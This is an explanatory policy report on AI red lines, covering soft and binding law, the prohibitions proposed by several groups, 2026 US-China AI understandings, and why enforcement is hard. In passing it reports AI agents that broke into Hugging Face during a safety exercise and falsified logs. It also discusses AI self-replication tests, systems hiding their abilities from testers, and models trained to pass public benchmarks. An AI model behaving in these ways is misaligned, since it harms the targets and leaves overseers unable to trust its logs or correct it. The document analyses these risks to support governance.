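# Red lines for AI: what non-binding norms and binding enforcement can each achieve

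## What is a red line, and when is a rule binding or enforced?

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a red line is a prohibition at a stated point, meant to hold whatever the expected benefit of crossing it. The idea comes from arms control, the laws of war and the ethics of absolute constraints. It entered AI policy as researchers, governments and companies began to name things that no AI system should do, or that nobody should do with one. In September 2025 two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. It asks governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026, and more than 300 public figures have signed it. Its organisers describe red lines as bans on what is "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

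The call also asks for "robust enforcement mechanisms", which is a separate request. Governments can agree on a line without making it law, and they can make it law without anyone checking who crosses it.

### Prohibition and managed risk

Most safety regulation limits risk rather than prohibiting an activity. A nuclear regulator assesses how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, and licenses the plant if the operator gets the risk low enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable in principle. Under the chemical weapons treaty, for example, a stockpile of nerve gas is unlawful however well a government guards it.

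AI law has both approaches. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, bans practices it classes as an "unacceptable risk", such as social scoring (rating people on their conduct and treating them accordingly), however carefully a company carries them out. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarize it, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "catastrophic risk", meaning risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their plans for reducing it. Jackson and colleagues count both laws as steps toward enforceable red lines. That seems too generous to the Californian law, because a developer can meet the duty they describe by assessing the risk and publishing its plan, and that duty doesn't forbid it to build the model.

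Company pledges also often make their limits conditional. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under this wording, developers must manage a risk that reaches the threshold, but the risk is not prohibited outright.

Setting a red line still requires weighing harms against benefits. Legislators who banned social scoring had to judge that it does more harm than good. They made that judgment once, in advance and for all cases, so an official or engineer who later faces a particular case may not weigh it again. As a result, the ban will sometimes stop a harmless case.

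### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, divides AI red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. A ban on a use might forbid a police force to run AI-based mass surveillance in public places, even though the software is able to do it. A ban on a behaviour applies to the system itself, and might forbid an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to spy on people through their webcams, even where doing so would help it with a legitimate request. In the police case the offender is whoever deployed the software, while in the webcam case the design has failed and people may not have intended any harm.

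Other proposals add capabilities. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which reports on a closed session of 76 experts in London, discusses use cases, behaviours and capabilities together. A ban on a capability level makes it an offence to build or release a system with certain powers, whatever anyone does with it. One example is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its Article I would bar every party from developing or deploying superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than the best humans at most or all things, regardless of the owner's intentions or the system's behaviour.

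Behaviours and capabilities are easy to confuse. Russell and his co-authors write that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves, and a system breaks that rule by making a copy. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also classes self-replication as a behaviour, but its wording would ban developing and deploying systems *capable* of replicating without human authorisation. A developer can break that rule before any copy exists. To show a violation, an inspector would need to find a copy under the first rule and a test result demonstrating the capability under the second.

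Whether a red line bans a use, a behaviour or a capability also affects when it applies. According to the World Economic Forum piece, bans on uses would operate mostly after the fact, through penalties, as other limits on human conduct do, while bans on behaviours may need design requirements beforehand. Bans on capabilities would place the burden earlier still. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities, with developers having to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a specified dangerous capability.

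### Soft law and binding law

Many existing AI red lines are soft law. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, define this as "non-binding norms, codes of conducts, principles, standards, or guidelines", which lack "the enforceable character of hard law". They use the term broadly enough to include an insurer's conditions for cover or a journal's ethical requirements for publication. A more typical example is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It calls for a prohibition on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. All 193 member states adopted it in 2021, but it is still not law. A member state that starts a mass surveillance programme breaks its commitment, but the Recommendation gives nobody a legal claim against it.

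Binding law creates a legal obligation for those it addresses. Between states, it usually takes the form of a treaty, which binds a state because the state consented to it. A government normally consents in two steps. It first signs the treaty, which signals that it intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies the treaty by obtaining whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and formally confirming that it accepts the obligations. A state that missed the signing can usually accede later, with the same effect as ratifying. A treaty generally takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, for instance, opened for signature in September 2024 but needed five ratifications to take effect. Its rules bind the states that ratify it, although the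 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes them as binding on signatories.

A treaty obligation rests on consent, so a state can refuse it and can often withdraw later. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Most arms control agreements repeat that clause, and the withdrawing state judges for itself whether the condition is met. States that never join or that leave are called hold-outs, and the treaty does not bind them. A red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefit of crossing it, but withdrawal clauses let a state leave lawfully if it thinks the benefit is large enough.

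Companies build most advanced AI, but a treaty of this kind does not bind them directly. It obliges states, and each state must then pass or apply its own law against the companies in its territory. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, for example, each party promises not to develop superintelligence itself and to prohibit and prevent its development within its jurisdiction. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* likewise expect national regulators to license advanced systems, order audits and punish violations. If a state ratifies the treaty but passes no such law, the state is in breach, but a company developing the prohibited system there may have done nothing illegal. The European Union is unusual because its members have given it the power to make regulations that apply directly to companies, such as the AI Act.

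### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" and "non-binding" are only a first cut. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed a finer measure that scholars of international relations still use. They rate an international rule on three scales, each of which can vary independently of the others:

- *Obligation* is the degree to which the rule legally binds those it addresses, so that international law governs their conduct under it.
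- *Precision* is the degree to which the rule states unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids.
- *Delegation* is the degree to which the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and perhaps to make further rules.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 scores low on obligation, precision and delegation. It was explicitly aspirational, its terms were fairly general and the institutions behind it were weak. The 1963 test ban scores high on obligation and precision, since it binds its parties and an explosion in the atmosphere is hard to mistake for anything else. It scores close to zero on delegation because the parties gave almost no authority to any outside body. A treaty can also be binding but vague. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith"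 on nuclear disarmament, wording loose enough that a government can claim to be complying for decades.

An injured state can make a legal claim, demand reparation and take proportionate countermeasures under a binding agreement, whereas under a declaration it can argue and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues admit that it remained to be shown whether this makes a substantial difference in practice where no strong third party is involved. Their evidence that it does is indirect. States take great care over which form they choose, so they presumably believe the difference matters.

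Precision and delegation can partly substitute for each other. The Sherman Act, the United States' antitrust statute, has a vague ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade", but courts have spent more than a century working out what it covers. International rules seldom have such courts behind them, and Abbott and colleagues point out that the actors a vague norm should restrain are usually the ones who interpret it. Several AI developers' safety policies also use a vague threshold, "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues think the phrase identifies a real danger but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Without an outside body to apply the threshold, the developer decides what counts as meaningful.

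*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a way to make red lines more precise. Drafters define what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This should work fairly well for self-replication, because copying is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, because a system that acquires more computing power may just be doing its assigned job efficiently.

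### Binding and enforced

Enforcement means detecting breaches and penalizing them. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their definition of law, though many students of international politics once treated it as part of what makes a rule law, and so took little interest in international law. Abbott and colleagues also leave out compliance, because if "law" meant "rules that states obey", nobody could ask whether making a rule into law leads states to obey it.

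A non-binding rule can be enforced too. Wallach and colleagues write that soft law lacks an enforceable character, but also that it "can entail non-legal enforcement". The two statements are consistent if "enforceable" means enforceable in court. An insurer, for example, can penalize a careless laboratory by refusing to cover it, even if no treaty exists. Still, soft law on AI is rarely enforced in any way. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, calls this lack of enforcement the main weakness of such instruments, which depend on reputation, public scrutiny and companies' own internal controls. UNESCO's Recommendation asks member states to report periodically on what they have done, with no legal sanction attached.

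Whether a rule is binding and whether anyone enforces it are therefore two questions, and real instruments exist for every combination of answers.

| | Little or no enforcement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Not legally binding** | UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) | Financial Action Task Force standards |
| **Legally binding** | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |

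The cloning declaration, a General Assembly text, calls on states to prohibit human cloning but has no mechanism for monitoring or enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, binds its parties not to have biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering that have no treaty force, but it can put countries that fall short on a public list that makes banks wary of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both legal force and a permanent body of inspectors.

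These placements are approximate. For example, the cell for the Biological Weapons Convention means that it has no standing machinery, but a party can still complain to the UN Security Council. The table also leaves out how well each instrument has worked.

### What a speed limit can show

Judging whether a rule has worked requires three more terms, which a speed limit can illustrate. Suppose a town sets a limit of 55 miles per hour. A driver who stays under 55 is in *compliance*, whether they respect the law, fear a fine or have an old car that can't go faster. *Verification* is gathering evidence that does not depend on the driver's word, such as speed camera readings. Fining a driver for speeding is part of enforcement. *Effectiveness* is how much the limit itself changes how fast people drive.

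The level of compliance with a rule does not show how much the rule changes behaviour. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who would normally do 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would get perfect compliance and change nothing. A vague sign reading "drive slowly" might do more if drivers took it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed, because they would slow to 40. (Abbott and colleagues add that vagueness more often lets people interpret a rule in their own favour.) Conversely, if a limit of 30 brought the same drivers down from 50 to 35, they would all be breaking the law, even though the limit had slowed them by 15 miles per hour.

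A camera can measure whether drivers comply with the sign, but measuring the sign's effectiveness requires an estimate of how they would have driven without it. The same difficulty applies to AI. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. If neither country ever intended to give AI that control, both can comply fully even though the agreement changed nothing. Russell and his co-authors seem to have this problem in mind when they say that a red line must be non-trivial to comply with if it is to advance safety engineering, and that a simple output filter should not be enough to satisfy it.

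## Which red lines for AI have been named, and by whom?

Four main texts from 2021 to early 2026 contain at least sixteen different prohibitions on AI. Governments adopted only one of the texts. The other three came from scientists and civil-society groups, who can propose a red line but can't commit a state to it.

### The four lists

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, the oldest of the four and the one that governments adopted, calls for bans on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Both terms are open to interpretation. A city that films every street to manage traffic and deletes the footage after a day could plausibly deny that this is mass surveillance. UNESCO asks states to report and, as Wallach and colleagues mention, helps individual governments put its principles into practice. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* say that a subgroup of UNESCO's network of civil-society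 groups and academics is working on further red lines.

In March 2024 leading AI scientists, Chinese and American ones among them, agreed on a very different list in Beijing. They met under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

- *Autonomous replication or improvement.* No system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".
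- *Power seeking.* No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- *Weapons.* No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- *Cyberattacks.* No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- *Deception.* No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other four lines.

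An inspector could not apply words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" without a figure or a test for each. The entry on replication is more exact but very broad. It covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, and it requires human assistance as well as approval. An AI that built its successor alone would therefore cross the line even if its laboratory had approved the plan. The entry on deception protects the others, because a system that hides its abilities during a test could cross any other line unnoticed.

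The scientists also recommended a plan for enforcement, but had no power to impose it. Governments would register AI models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if their regulations met a global standard, and international auditors would check whether they did. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. Developers and public funders would both spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

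The *Global Call* followed on 22 September 2025. By late July 2026 its signatories included 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), 11 former heads of state and ministers, and more than 90 organisations. The call is a few paragraphs long and lists no prohibitions. Its organisers give ten examples separately, but say the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines".

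Some of these examples are much easier to apply than others. One would ban systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human. A tester could begin to check for this by asking the system what it is. Another would ban the uncontrolled release of hacking agents, including those that find and exploit unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Whether a tool broke that rule would depend partly on how fast its targets install updates.

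Since the launch, the organisers say they have been in contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. They say the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But the campaign convened all six workshops, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six unconnected groups would be.

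The Future Society hosted one of these workshops in London in December 2025, at a conference called the Athens Roundtable, and published the results in February 2026. The participants came from 16 countries and included people from governments, AI companies and international bodies. They did not adopt any red lines, and the published ones "do not represent full consensus". The Athens report has the longest list, with entries that the others lack. Participants discussed banning AI that encourages self-harm, AI that operates power grids or financial systems without a human to carry out its recommendations, and AI that decides criminal sentences.

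Its precision is also uneven. A ban on models that update their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in real time is specific enough for an engineer to follow. But a ban on releasing any system that can shift beliefs "at a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users" leaves almost all the interpretation to whoever applies it. Participants saw a related difficulty with self-improvement. AI systems already help train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would fall partway along an existing process, and somebody would call it arbitrary.

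As a next step, the participants broadly preferred gradual work to waiting for a treaty. They suggested, for example, writing red lines into government purchasing rules and drafting model laws for countries to adapt. This preference is somewhat at odds with the *Global Call*'s deadline, which The Future Society had helped set less than three months earlier.

Both groups looked to that year's government meetings. The organisers of the *Global Call* hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July would produce a document defining a set of them. In late July, their progress account mentioned a workshop in Delhi during the summit but no red line that governments adopted there, and it still described the Geneva meeting as upcoming.

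### What recurs

The table compares the four lists. "Risk only" means the Athens participants named a danger but did not draft a ban on it.

| Prohibition | UNESCO (2021) | IDAIS (2024) | *Global Call* examples (2025) | The Future Society (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Yes | – | Yes | Political surveillance |
| Social scoring | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
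| Self-replication or self-improvement | – | Yes | Yes | Self-improvement |
| Cyberattacks | – | Yes | Yes | Risk only |
| Power seeking | – | Yes | – | Access to money and computing |
| Misleading developers or regulators | – | Yes | – | Hidden communication between systems |
| Killing without human control | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear launch decisions | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | – | – | Yes | Yes |
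| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Posing as a human | – | – | Yes | – |
| Systems that nobody can shut down | – | – | Yes | Risk only |
| Encouraging self-harm | – | – | – | Yes |
| Running critical infrastructure | – | – | – | Yes |
| Deciding criminal sentences | – | – | – | Yes |

No prohibition appears on all four lists. Self-improvement and help with weapons of mass destruction each appear on three, as does surveillance if the narrower Athens version counts. UNESCO's two prohibitions don't overlap with the five from Beijing. UNESCO's member states named things that people in power might do with AI, while the scientists in Beijing mostly named things that a system might do or be able to do.

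The later lists also draw on the earlier ones. The *Global Call* credits its surveillance example to UNESCO and its self-replication example to Chinese and American scientists. The Future Society helped run the call and later hosted the London session. Some of the repetition therefore comes from ideas spreading rather than from separate groups reaching them independently.

Red lines under the same heading can also set different rules. On weapons of mass destruction, the Beijing wording applies to any system that substantially helps someone design them. The *Global Call* example would ban *deploying* such a system, so a company that built one and kept it in the laboratory would breach the Beijing rule but not the *Global Call* one. The Athens version would forbid answers containing information that could help malicious actors develop such weapons.

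### How soft law finds a red line

Someone has to turn these general worries into precise rules, and much of that work can start without a treaty. Wallach and colleagues, drawing on expert workshops held in 2023, describe ten functions that soft law can perform, from international dialogue to certification. They also propose a wider, five-part framework for governing AI. Only one part, a body with limited powers to promote compliance with global standards, would need a treaty.

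Experts draft red lines at meetings, and incidents then show where the wording is unclear. The Beijing scientists named autonomous cyberattacks in 2024 but put no figure on "serious financial losses". In 2026, as Voice of America (VOA) reports in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Whether the attack met the Beijing wording depends on how much damage is "serious". If investigators recorded such cases in a standard form, including what each system did and the losses it caused, experts could base the figure on real examples.

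Wallach and colleagues want four international registries. The first would record harmful incidents, including those that never became public. The second would list new and expected uses of AI, to give governments time to prepare. The third would hold each system's history of tests, updates and deployments, so that a country without its own testers could learn from one that has them. The fourth would record where data, code and models came from, which could help investigators find other products built on a faulty model. Because companies keep much of this information confidential, Wallach and colleagues also want protected channels for whistleblowers.

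Shared tests can help regulators decide where a red line should fall. The Future Society suggests "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task alone, how well they do it with an AI system's help and how well the system does it by itself. To apply this to manipulation, researchers could measure how many listeners change their minds in each condition. A much higher number in the two conditions that involve AI would show that the system adds a real capability. Regulators could set a threshold for this difference, and independent assessors could then certify systems against it.

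Incident records can inform red lines only after something has gone wrong. They suit frequent, individually small harms, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm, but are a poor way to discover where to draw the line on engineered pandemics. The Future Society would also count near misses, which helps somewhat, and the Beijing scientists want working tests before there is a meaningful risk of any system crossing a line. Specialists mostly have to identify the gravest harms in advance. In March 2026, for instance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a list of ways people could misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons.

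Wallach and colleagues would bring several of these jobs together in a new Global AI Observatory, for which they set out six tasks:

- keep a global database of incidents in a standard format;
- keep a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects;
- gather facts on investment, locations and uses;
- convene working groups on the effects on work, education, media and health care;
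- draft model laws and help governments adapt them;
- publish a yearly report with scenarios for the next two to three years.

They think the observatory would benefit from a treaty or at least a formal resolution, but could begin without either. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already has an AI policy observatory, but it has different aims and its membership isn't worldwide. None of the new observatory's six tasks would let it ban anything. Its staff would collect evidence, and governments would still have to decide what to prohibit.

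### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

When US President Donald Trump hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the versions published by both governments. The texts are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for it.

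This agreement contains no red line, since it forbids nothing. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a China specialist whom VOA interviewed, expects that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Agreeing on that threshold would at least require them to say which events they both regard as serious. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

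Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent announced an agreement much closer to a red line. He said on CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

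Neither government appears to have published a text of this understanding. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published the following week, reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. In the Chinese account, which Global Times relays in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. The public therefore knows of the commitment only from what one American official said in an interview.

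Bessent gave several versions of the arrangement, and they differ in what they would allow. In one, humans take part in "any" military decision that AI makes; in another, AI may not be autonomous "for major military actions"; and in a third, nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Suppose a general orders an offensive and a drone then picks its own targets. That would break the first version but not the third, because a human launched the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have also yet to settle what counts as "major".

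The 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons was narrower and better documented. The White House put it in a written statement and the official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It was no more binding than the Shenzhen understanding, but each government can hold the other to its published statement.

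Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to reject global rules. On the day he met Xi, he told the leaders there, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He sounded more flexible afterwards, saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Perhaps Trump will accept limited arrangements with China, the one country he regards as a serious competitor, but refuse rules written by many states. Nothing he said in Shenzhen suggests that he would join the kind of treaty proposed in the *Global Call*.

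### Signatures and the 2026 deadline

No government has signed the *Global Call*, which is a request to governments. Its signatories include prominent people such as Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, but they can't give consent on behalf of states. The campaign also endorses no particular red line, so its signatories have agreed that there should be prohibitions without agreeing to any specific one.

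The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation. This suggests that not everyone who builds advanced AI considers prohibitions unworkable. But it is weak evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic would accept, because Pachocki and Clinton signed as individuals.

States have agreed to fewer red lines, and have given up little by doing so. The two prohibitions that UNESCO's members accepted have no legal force, and the Shenzhen understanding is unwritten. Governments are still negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons.

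The call demands a finished agreement by the end of 2026, which is very unlikely to happen. Its organisers' own timetable always aimed for less by then, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to open treaty talks. By late July they had reported neither. They did count US Vice President JD Vance among the political leaders who had publicly supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with what Trump said in Shenzhen.

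The last meeting on The Future Society's calendar for the year is the G20 summit, which the United States will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A group of willing states could still issue its statement without American support, but the treaty talks that followed would begin without the United States, which leads the field by Trump's account and most others.

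## Why is a prohibition easier to agree on than to police?

Governments can agree on a prohibition in one meeting. To police it, they have to settle what the words mean, look for breaches as long as the rule lasts, distinguish them from lawful work, and penalize offenders, which usually does the governments some harm too. Negotiators can make the text easier to sign by leaving all of this out.

### Four reasons for the gap

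Broad wording lets each party read its own meaning into a rule. According to the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the two countries are working to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Nobody is likely to object to that, but the two sides may not mean the same thing by misuse. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers worry mostly about political and social risks, including deepfakes of leaders and chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan. An American official is unlikely to call a chatbot's remarks on Taiwan misuse. The planned channel for AI "incidents" has the same problem. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in that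 used AI or a market crash. Diplomats can leave that question open until something happens, but then the channel's staff may have to answer it within hours.

Policing also has to continue indefinitely after governments reach an agreement. Inspectors have to keep up with new models, data centres and companies every year, and ten years of clean inspections don't guarantee that the next training run will comply. The prospect of lasting enforcement can make the agreement itself harder to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live under for a long time. Some prohibitions may therefore be easy to agree on because nobody expects to enforce them. The September arrangement, as War on the Rocks points out, came with no means of enforcement or verification.

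Breaches are also hard to detect because they happen in private and often look like permitted work. A forbidden training run can use the same chips, electricity, engineers and building as a lawful one.

Finally, punishing an offender also hurts the state that does it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, starts from the fact that there is no international sovereign to enforce agreements, so states must do it themselves. For example, a government that cuts off trade with an offender takes business away from its own exporters. When many states share an interest in a rule, each would prefer that another bear such losses.

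### From a sentence to an enforceable rule

The prohibition "No AI system may copy itself without authorisation" is short and sounds exact, but drafters would need to settle a definition, a test, a threshold, the evidence and the jurisdiction before a court could apply it.

Enforcing a ban on AI self-replication first requires a definition of a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, its application code and the software environment it runs in. Under this definition, an agent that uploads only its weights to a hidden server hasn't replicated itself, although anyone who found the file could add the missing software and run the model. The definition can also cover authorised copying, such as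 when a company lets an agent add copies of itself overnight, with nobody supervising, whenever traffic rises.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets a higher bar, requiring the system to also spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without help. Whether AI has already reached the line can depend on the definition. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* placed AI at the time well below the level needed for autonomous replication. A month later, *SOCK* (2025), which presents a self-replication benchmark, cited a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*.

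The drafters then need a test. The 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* had an agent run a service under heavy load and measured how often it noticed the overload, copied itself and restored the service, all without help. A competent engineer would also add copies in that setting. The 2026 edition adds a more hostile setting, in which an automated process periodically scales down the agent's services to reclaim computing resources, so copying becomes a way to keep running. Since this rule bans a behaviour rather than a capability, regulators would need to know whether a system copies itself unasked. *SOCK*'s tasks, code and logs are public, so a regulator could rerun a developer's test, but a developer could also train a model to behave well on those tasks.

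A ban on unauthorised self-copying is easy to apply after the fact, because a single copy breaches it. Before release, a regulator has to decide how rare such copying must be to be acceptable. If a system copies itself without permission in one run in a thousand, a regulator has about a 90% chance of seeing no copies in 100 test runs, and would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If customers then ran the system a million times a day, it would make about 1,000 forbidden copies each day. A stricter limit doesn't solve everything either. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said of a similar red line, against autonomous self-improvement, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract danger behind it.

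An investigator who finds a second copy of a system must still show that the system made it, rather than an engineer, and that nobody with authority approved it. Proving that an approval never existed is hard, so drafters could shift the burden of proof to operators by requiring them to keep a signed approval for every copy and treating any copy without one as unauthorised. An inspector would then compare a list of running copies with a list of approvals. But the operator keeps both lists, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs, so the inspector would also want a technical check that does not depend on the operator's records.

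The last difficulty in policing a prohibition is jurisdiction. A court can't fine a program, so the rule has to make a person or company answerable for what the program does. An American developer's agent, working for a customer in Brazil, might copy itself onto a rented server in Singapore. The United States would have jurisdiction over the developer, Brazil over the customer and Singapore over the data centre. Unless a treaty assigns the duty to act, each government may wait for the others. If the server is in a country that hasn't agreed to the prohibition, investigators may never be able to inspect it.

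A usable rule might therefore read: an operator commits an offence if an AI system under its control starts a working copy of its own weights, or of a modified version of them, on any machine for which the operator has no signed approval. States could accept the eight-word prohibition and still disagree about the meaning of "operator", "control", "working" and "modified", and about who may sign.

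### When a known line is enough

Some rules need little policing because nobody gains by breaking them. Suppose two countries must each choose a format for reporting AI incidents, and the reports are useful only if the formats match. In the table, the first number in each cell is country 1's payoff and the second is country 2's.

| | Country 2 uses format A | Country 2 uses format B |
|---|---|---|
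| **Country 1 uses format A** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Country 1 uses format B** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is a coordination problem. An announcement is enough to solve it, because once both governments know that the format is A, a government that switches to B only hurts itself.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by breaking the rule, whatever the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country either restrains itself or races, which means developing AGI faster but less safely. The first to build AGI gets a large prize and the other gets a smaller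 one. If either races, both face an added risk of catastrophe.

The next table applies their formulas to illustrative values: a first prize of 12, a second prize of 2, a shared cost of 2, and a 10% chance that a country comes first if it restrains itself while the other races.

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 7, 7 | 1, 9 |
| **Country 1 races** | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |

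Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 7, and if both race, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, although they could have had 7. Drawing a line between restraint and racing doesn't change these payoffs, so both countries still have the same reason to race.

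Enforcement changes the payoffs. Suppose a country that races can expect a penalty worth 5. Racing against a restrained rival now brings 4 instead of 9, and racing against a racing rival brings 0 instead of 5. Restraint is better in both cases, so each country has a reason to hold back even if it distrusts the other.

*Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal, 1985) calls it a mistake to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation between states. Negotiators therefore need to know whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem before they ask for inspectors.

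### Is restraint rational for the United States and China?

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), adds that governments can constrain development in ways that they can verify, report and audit.

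It isn't enough for the first claim that both countries would be better off if both held back. That is already true in the prisoner's dilemma above, and both race anyway. Racing must also be a bad choice for a country whose rival is holding back. Abraham and colleagues work out when this happens. If *A* is the first prize, *B* the second prize, *x* the restrained country's chance of coming first against a racing rival, and *c* the shared cost, racing stops being the better choice against a restrained rival once

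*c* > (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*).

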